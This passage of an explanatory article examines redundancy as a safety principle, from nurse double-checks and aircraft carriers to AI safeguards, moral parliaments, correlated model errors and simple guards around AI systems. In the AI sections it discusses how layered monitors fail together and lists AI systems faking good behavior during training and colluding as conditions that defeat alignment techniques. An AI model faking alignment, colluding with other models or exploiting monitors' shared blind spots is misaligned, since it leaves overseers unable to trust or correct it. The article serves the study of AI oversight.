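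Among doses for which policy required double-checking, it had no statistically significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. The estimate is imprecise because only 231 of these doses lacked a complete double-check. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

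The result was different where double-checking was optional. Nurses chose to do it for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. People may check more carefully when they have decided a check is worthwhile, but the study was observational, and nurses who ask for a second check may also be more careful in other ways. The study included only 36 independent checks, so it provides little evidence of how well the required procedure would work if nurses followed it.

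Other research suggests why double-checking medication may not work as intended. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, a nurse explained why rechecking a familiar dose seemed pointless: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The wards also lacked the staff and time for independent checks. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems, such as junior nurses who hesitate to question a senior colleague. It recommends requiring independent checks mainly in higher-risk situations and providing the staff to do them properly. An earlier review cited there found only three good-quality studies of double-checking, and only one of these reported a significant reduction in errors.

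### Organizations that rely on redundancy

Some researchers have been much more optimistic about redundancy among people. In 1969, the political scientist Martin Landau argued that reformers were wrong to treat all duplication and overlap in government as waste. Drawing on von Neumann's work on unreliable components, he argued that an organization with suitable overlap can be more reliable than any of its parts. One of his examples was the American constitution, with its two legislative chambers and separate courts.

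Researchers at Berkeley later looked for what they called high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Almost everyone involved in landing an aircraft constantly exchanges information over several channels, so that someone will notice if anything is out of place. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop flight operations when circumstances require it, without asking permission. Superiors don't punish sailors who turn out to be wrong, and often publicly congratulate those who are right.

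A ship has little room for spare staff, so the Navy gets much of its redundancy from people who have other jobs. Rochlin and colleagues describe a strategy called "stressing the survivor", in which units normally work below capacity so they can take over if another unit fails. Most officers also know several jobs besides their own. The backups differ in structure from the units they replace, which gives the ship some diversity as well as redundancy.

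Drawing on studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other organizations, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini argued more broadly in 1991 that good training, a strong priority on safety and extensive redundancy can prevent the accidents Perrow considered inevitable. These practices could counteract shirking, since many people watch each job and anyone can raise an alarm. But the researchers chose organizations that already had good records, so it is hard to know how much of their success came from redundancy. Roberts later noted in *Organizing for Reliability* that the units studied were not necessarily representative even of their own organizations.

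Dulac and colleagues object that these organizations do not test Perrow's theory, because they are neither complex nor tightly coupled in his sense. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes, and divide the sky into sectors that affect each other as little as possible. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in such organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is the opposite of interactive complexity. The low-ranking sailor can stop a landing but cannot order one, so a false alarm leads only to a delay, and it makes sense to let any one person raise it. An organization that cannot safely stop its operations would find this practice harder to copy.

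### Accidents in which no part fails

Dulac and colleagues accept much of Perrow's criticism of redundancy but reject his conclusion that some accidents are inevitable. They argue that Perrow treats redundancy as the only engineering remedy, when it is among the least effective and most expensive. Designers can often remove a hazard, for instance by using a material that isn't dangerous. They can fit connectors that prevent a cable from being plugged into the wrong socket. They can also make a system simpler or more loosely coupled, which reduces the properties that Perrow blamed for accidents. Such changes may reduce efficiency, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

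Redundancy is least useful when an accident happens without any component failing. In 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander extended its legs as it descended, and the movement produced brief false signals. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would indicate a landing, so the software shut down the engines too early, and the spacecraft crashed. According to Dulac and colleagues, the legs and the software both worked correctly, but the designers had not accounted for the interaction between them. A second copy of the software would have shut down the engines too. An independent measurement of altitude might have prevented the crash, but only if the designers had required it to agree with the leg signals before the engines could stop.

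## Redundancy in AI systems

AI safety researchers borrowed the principle of redundancy from older safety-critical industries. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists it among seven design principles that these industries share and that could also make AI safer. The paper defines redundancy as "using similar components to remove single points of failure". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) urges AI companies to adopt five such principles, including redundancy.

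The fullest treatment of redundancy in this line of work is in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. It lists redundancy first among eight safe design principles. Its definition no longer requires similar components, which is an improvement, because similar components are the most likely to share a fault. The book's examples include a car's handbrake, which can slow the car if the foot brake fails, and asking several doctors for a diagnosis. *Safe Design Principles*, on the book's website, adds the many wires in a suspension bridge's cable. The wires are much less diverse than the brakes, since they are copies of one part and the same salt air can corrode them all.

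Hendrycks also cites Perrow's objection that redundancy makes a system more complex. Redundant monitoring systems may give people contradictory instructions, leaving them unsure which to follow. If one monitor flags an AI agent's action and another clears it, the operator needs a rule for disagreements, preferably one chosen in advance.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions", such as backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require redundancy or set a standard for how independent the backups must be. A July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

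### A parliament of moral theories

The textbook's example of redundancy inside an AI is a "moral parliament". In extreme cases, every well-known ethical theory recommends something that most people would find wrong, so Hendrycks doesn't want an AI to follow only one. The AI would instead simulate delegates for several theories, who would negotiate and vote to decide what it does.

Suppose a murderer asks Alex where a friend is hiding. Alex gives a 60% probability to utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on everyone's wellbeing and favors lying here. Deontology, which treats some acts as wrong whatever their consequences, gets 30% and opposes the lie. Contractarianism, which bases morality on rules people would agree to, gets 10% and mildly favors it. The parliament therefore has 60 utilitarian, 30 deontologist and 10 contractarian delegates. The utilitarians would win every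 vote under majority rule, so Hendrycks suggests choosing each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Alex would lie with 70% probability. Since any option with votes might win, the delegates have a reason to compromise, perhaps by having Alex withhold the location without lying.

These delegates differ from ordinary engineering backups. Two engines do the same job, and a pilot can usually tell when one has stopped, whereas ethical theories disagree even when nothing has gone wrong, and there is no agreed test for which one has failed. Under majority rule, the majority bloc in Alex's parliament is also a single point of failure, because removing the other 40 delegates would never change a decision.

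Voting by proportional chances solves that problem but can let a single faulty theory decide the outcome, whereas one faulty computer can't affect a majority vote of three. If three equally weighted theories vote by proportional chances and one recommends a catastrophe, the catastrophe happens a third of the time unless the delegates negotiate a compromise, so the parliament's safety depends heavily on how well the delegates bargain.

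The comparison with redundancy works better for an AI that chooses among a huge number of options. Even a small error rate will make some harmful options look excellent, and an AI that picks the best-looking option will tend to pick those. Hendrycks argues that a diverse parliament of theories is less likely to approve them. Suppose there are a million harmful options and each theory wrongly approves 1 in 10,000. One theory would approve 100. Two theories that erred independently would both approve an average of 0.01, but if half their errors came from a shared cause, they would both approve about 50.

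If one AI model simulates all the delegates in a moral parliament, their errors are likely to have shared causes. If the model wrongly rates a drug as harmless, a utilitarian delegate and a deontological one will both approve giving it to patients. A moral parliament therefore offers little protection against factual errors, although it could protect against a mistaken moral theory.

### Does each layer remove 90% of the risk?

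Hendrycks thinks it is often reasonable to assume that an added layer of defense removes about 90% of the remaining risk, and so adds one nine of reliability. His textbook illustrates this with three layers. First, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. They then add an "artificial conscience", a separate model that estimates how each action would affect human wellbeing and penalizes the very harmful ones. Finally, AI "watchdogs" monitor the system in use. If each layer stops 90% of what reaches it, 1,000 harmful attempts become 100, then 10, then 1.

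The estimate assumes, without measurement, that each layer stops 90% of the attempts that got past the earlier layers. A developer can test each layer separately and find that it stops 90% of all attempts, but those that get past the earlier layers are probably harder to stop. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 attempts are so unusual that every layer misses them, and each layer independently misses 50 of the other 950. Each layer on its own still stops 90%, but 100 attempts get past the first layer, about 53 get past two layers and about 50 get past all three. Three layers then give 1.3 nines of reliability instead of three, and the last layer stops only about 5% of what reaches it. Attackers make this worse by deliberately looking for the unusual cases.

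The three layers also don't all protect against the same harm. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop it from causing harm while carrying out an innocent request. Only the conscience and the watchdogs could stop that, so even if the layers were fully independent, there would be two nines of protection, not three. An estimate of protection against a particular failure should count only the layers that could stop it.

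### Do alignment techniques fail together?

AI developers increasingly rely on layered safeguards. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), OpenAI lists defense in depth among the core principles of its approach to safety. Dung and Mai asked whether different techniques for making AI systems behave as intended would fail under the same conditions.

They compared seven techniques:

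- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback replaces many of those ratings with an AI's, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model.
- Debate has two AIs argue before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
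- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results.

Dung and Mai then chose seven conditions that might cause several techniques to fail at once. They used published research and their own reasoning to judge which techniques each condition threatens.

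| Condition | Techniques it threatens | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
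| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behavior in training fails to carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback has five of them. These three techniques are also the cheapest to add to current methods, but a developer who combined them would get much less protection than from three techniques with different weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since they share only the last weakness in the table. Nobody has yet shown that debate can be built into the training of a leading model at reasonable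 cost.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with weaknesses that few others share to a more reliable one with common weaknesses. If the existing safeguards fail 10% of the time, a new technique that fails 5% of the time, but only when they also fail, lowers the overall failure rate to 5%. A technique that fails 20% of the time, but independently of them, lowers it to 2%.

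The table doesn't measure correlation, however. Two techniques that share a weakness may still fail on different occasions, and the table gives no probabilities. Some entries are also debatable. According to the table, iterated amplification has no problem with faked good behavior or collusion, but Dung and Mai say in their discussion that it may be prone to both. They call their analysis exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which may be more independent of training techniques than those techniques are of each other.

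### How many models is a group of models worth?

Two large studies in 2025 directly measured how correlated AI models' errors are, using questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

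Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. This is a problem when one AI checks another, because the checker is likely to miss errors it would make itself.

Effective number expresses correlation in more practical terms. It is the number of independent components that would give the same benefit as a given set of correlated ones. Suppose n estimates are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. Averaging independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n. Averaging correlated ones divides it by only

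n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent estimates is n if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so if the correlation ρ is 0.5, even a million estimates are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, applied this formula to 15 models. The models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi questions, which call for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up or measure. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 models would be equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Errors from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers from one model would be equivalent to 1.10 independent answers.

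A model tends to make the same mistake each time it answers a question. Averaging reduces the random scatter among its answers, but the typical answer is often far from the truth, and averaging can't correct that. Teams of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been independent and unbiased, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

Debate between the copies didn't help much either. Three rounds reduced the disagreement within teams by 93% but left the shared error essentially unchanged, so agreement among the copies was poor evidence that they were right. Teams of five different but similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of one of them, but none of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of the best model. Most of the models were small, with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so these figures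 may not apply to the leading models.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested stronger models with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each simulated player secretly followed one of two conventions for interpreting hints. The models read a record of the opening rounds and had to infer each player's convention. If several copies of a model do this, a correct copy can make up for another's mistake, unless all of them are wrong. The table covers only players who had received at least one hint, because the record contained no evidence about the others' conventions.

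| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy wrong | 32% | 11% |
| Three copies all wrong | 16% | 9% |
| The same, if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| Effective number of three copies | 1.64 | 1.11 |

Here the effective number is how many equally accurate independent readers would all be wrong together as often as the three copies were. The formula for averages is different, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for Fermi estimation.

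In this test, the stronger model, Opus, gained less from redundancy because most of its mistakes were ones that every copy made. If one copy of Opus misread a player, three other copies all made the same mistake 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. But one copy of Opus was wrong less often than three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were all wrong.

Giving Opus more time to think did not make its copies more independent, even when it used 13 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process). Using different models helped somewhat. Four Claude models were less accurate on average than Opus, but three different models from this group all misread a player 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus.

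Shared errors make backups less reliable, but they make a system more reliable when every part has to work. Beaumaster and Schrater give the example of two judgments that are each wrong 20% of the time. If one correct judgment is enough, the pair fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. If both judgments must be correct, the pair fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones.

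People share errors too. Beaumaster and Schrater found that three human forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For three people labeling images, the figure was 39 times. These comparisons were between people, so they don't show how well a person would catch an AI's mistakes.

Models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models haven't made the same mistake. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions about events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three models behave like one. But the study measured error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If three people each gave a 50% chance of heads on a series of coin tosses,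 their errors would have a correlation of 1 by this method, although none of them made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 therefore probably reflects events that nobody could have predicted. The models are also several generations old.

A vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, and the worst 57.7%. A vote among all 15 scored 84.3%, which is 19 fewer correct answers than Gemini alone. Equal votes let weaker models overrule the best one, but shared errors probably lowered the score too. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right on about 95% of questions.

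### Voting agents and simple guards

Some engineers are more optimistic about voting. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that splits a job into small steps, gives each step to several AI agents running on different models, and takes the most common answer. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of five agents is wrong about 0.12% of the time. With 13 agents, that falls to about one in a million, below the "six sigma" manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million.

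The paper also claims that the method tolerates correlations of nearly 0.99, but its own formula contradicts this. Under that formula, the system's error rate is at least the correlation multiplied by one agent's error rate, much as the beta factor limits the benefit of backup pumps. With a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.1, the system is wrong at least 0.5% of the time, however many agents vote, which is about 1,500 times the rate the six sigma standard allows. With a correlation of 0.99, the minimum is 4.95%, so voting barely reduces errors. Meeting the standard would require a correlation below 0.00007.

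Voting could still be worthwhile. With a correlation of 0.1, a vote among five agents would be wrong about 0.6% of the time, roughly one-eighth as often as a single agent. Splitting a job into small steps may reduce the correlation if the remaining errors are mostly random slips rather than shared misunderstandings. Developers would have to measure the correlation on their own tasks to know whether voting is worthwhile.

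In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) propose a different kind of redundancy. They argue that nobody can understand an AI system's behavior well enough to rely on it for a critical function, so engineers should surround it with simpler systems that limit what it can do, ideally including conventional software that people can check thoroughly. For example, an AI might choose a patient's dose of a drug while a short program blocks any dose above a fixed limit. The program contains much less medical knowledge than the AI, but there is no reason to expect it to make the same mistakes.

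Another advantage of a simple guard is that a short program may contain no faults at all, as Littlewood and Rushby explained in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). Suppose the AI chooses a dangerous dose 1 time in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the guard contains any relevant fault. Even if a faulty guard would fail every time the AI did, the chance of a dangerous dose getting through is at most 1 in 100,000. This calculation doesn't require the two systems' failures to be independent, because it already assumes the worst about a faulty guard. But the limit itself must be right, because even a perfectly written program would let dangerous doses through if its limit were wrong.

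The approach is harder to apply when the guard has to interpret its surroundings. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians must first detect them, which usually requires AI, and the guard may then miss the same pedestrians as the AI that drives the car. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing this dependence by using diverse sensors and models, and by restricting the conditions in which the system operates. Language models pose a similar difficulty. A conventional program can cap how much money an AI agent spends, but it can't easily detect misleading advice from the agent.
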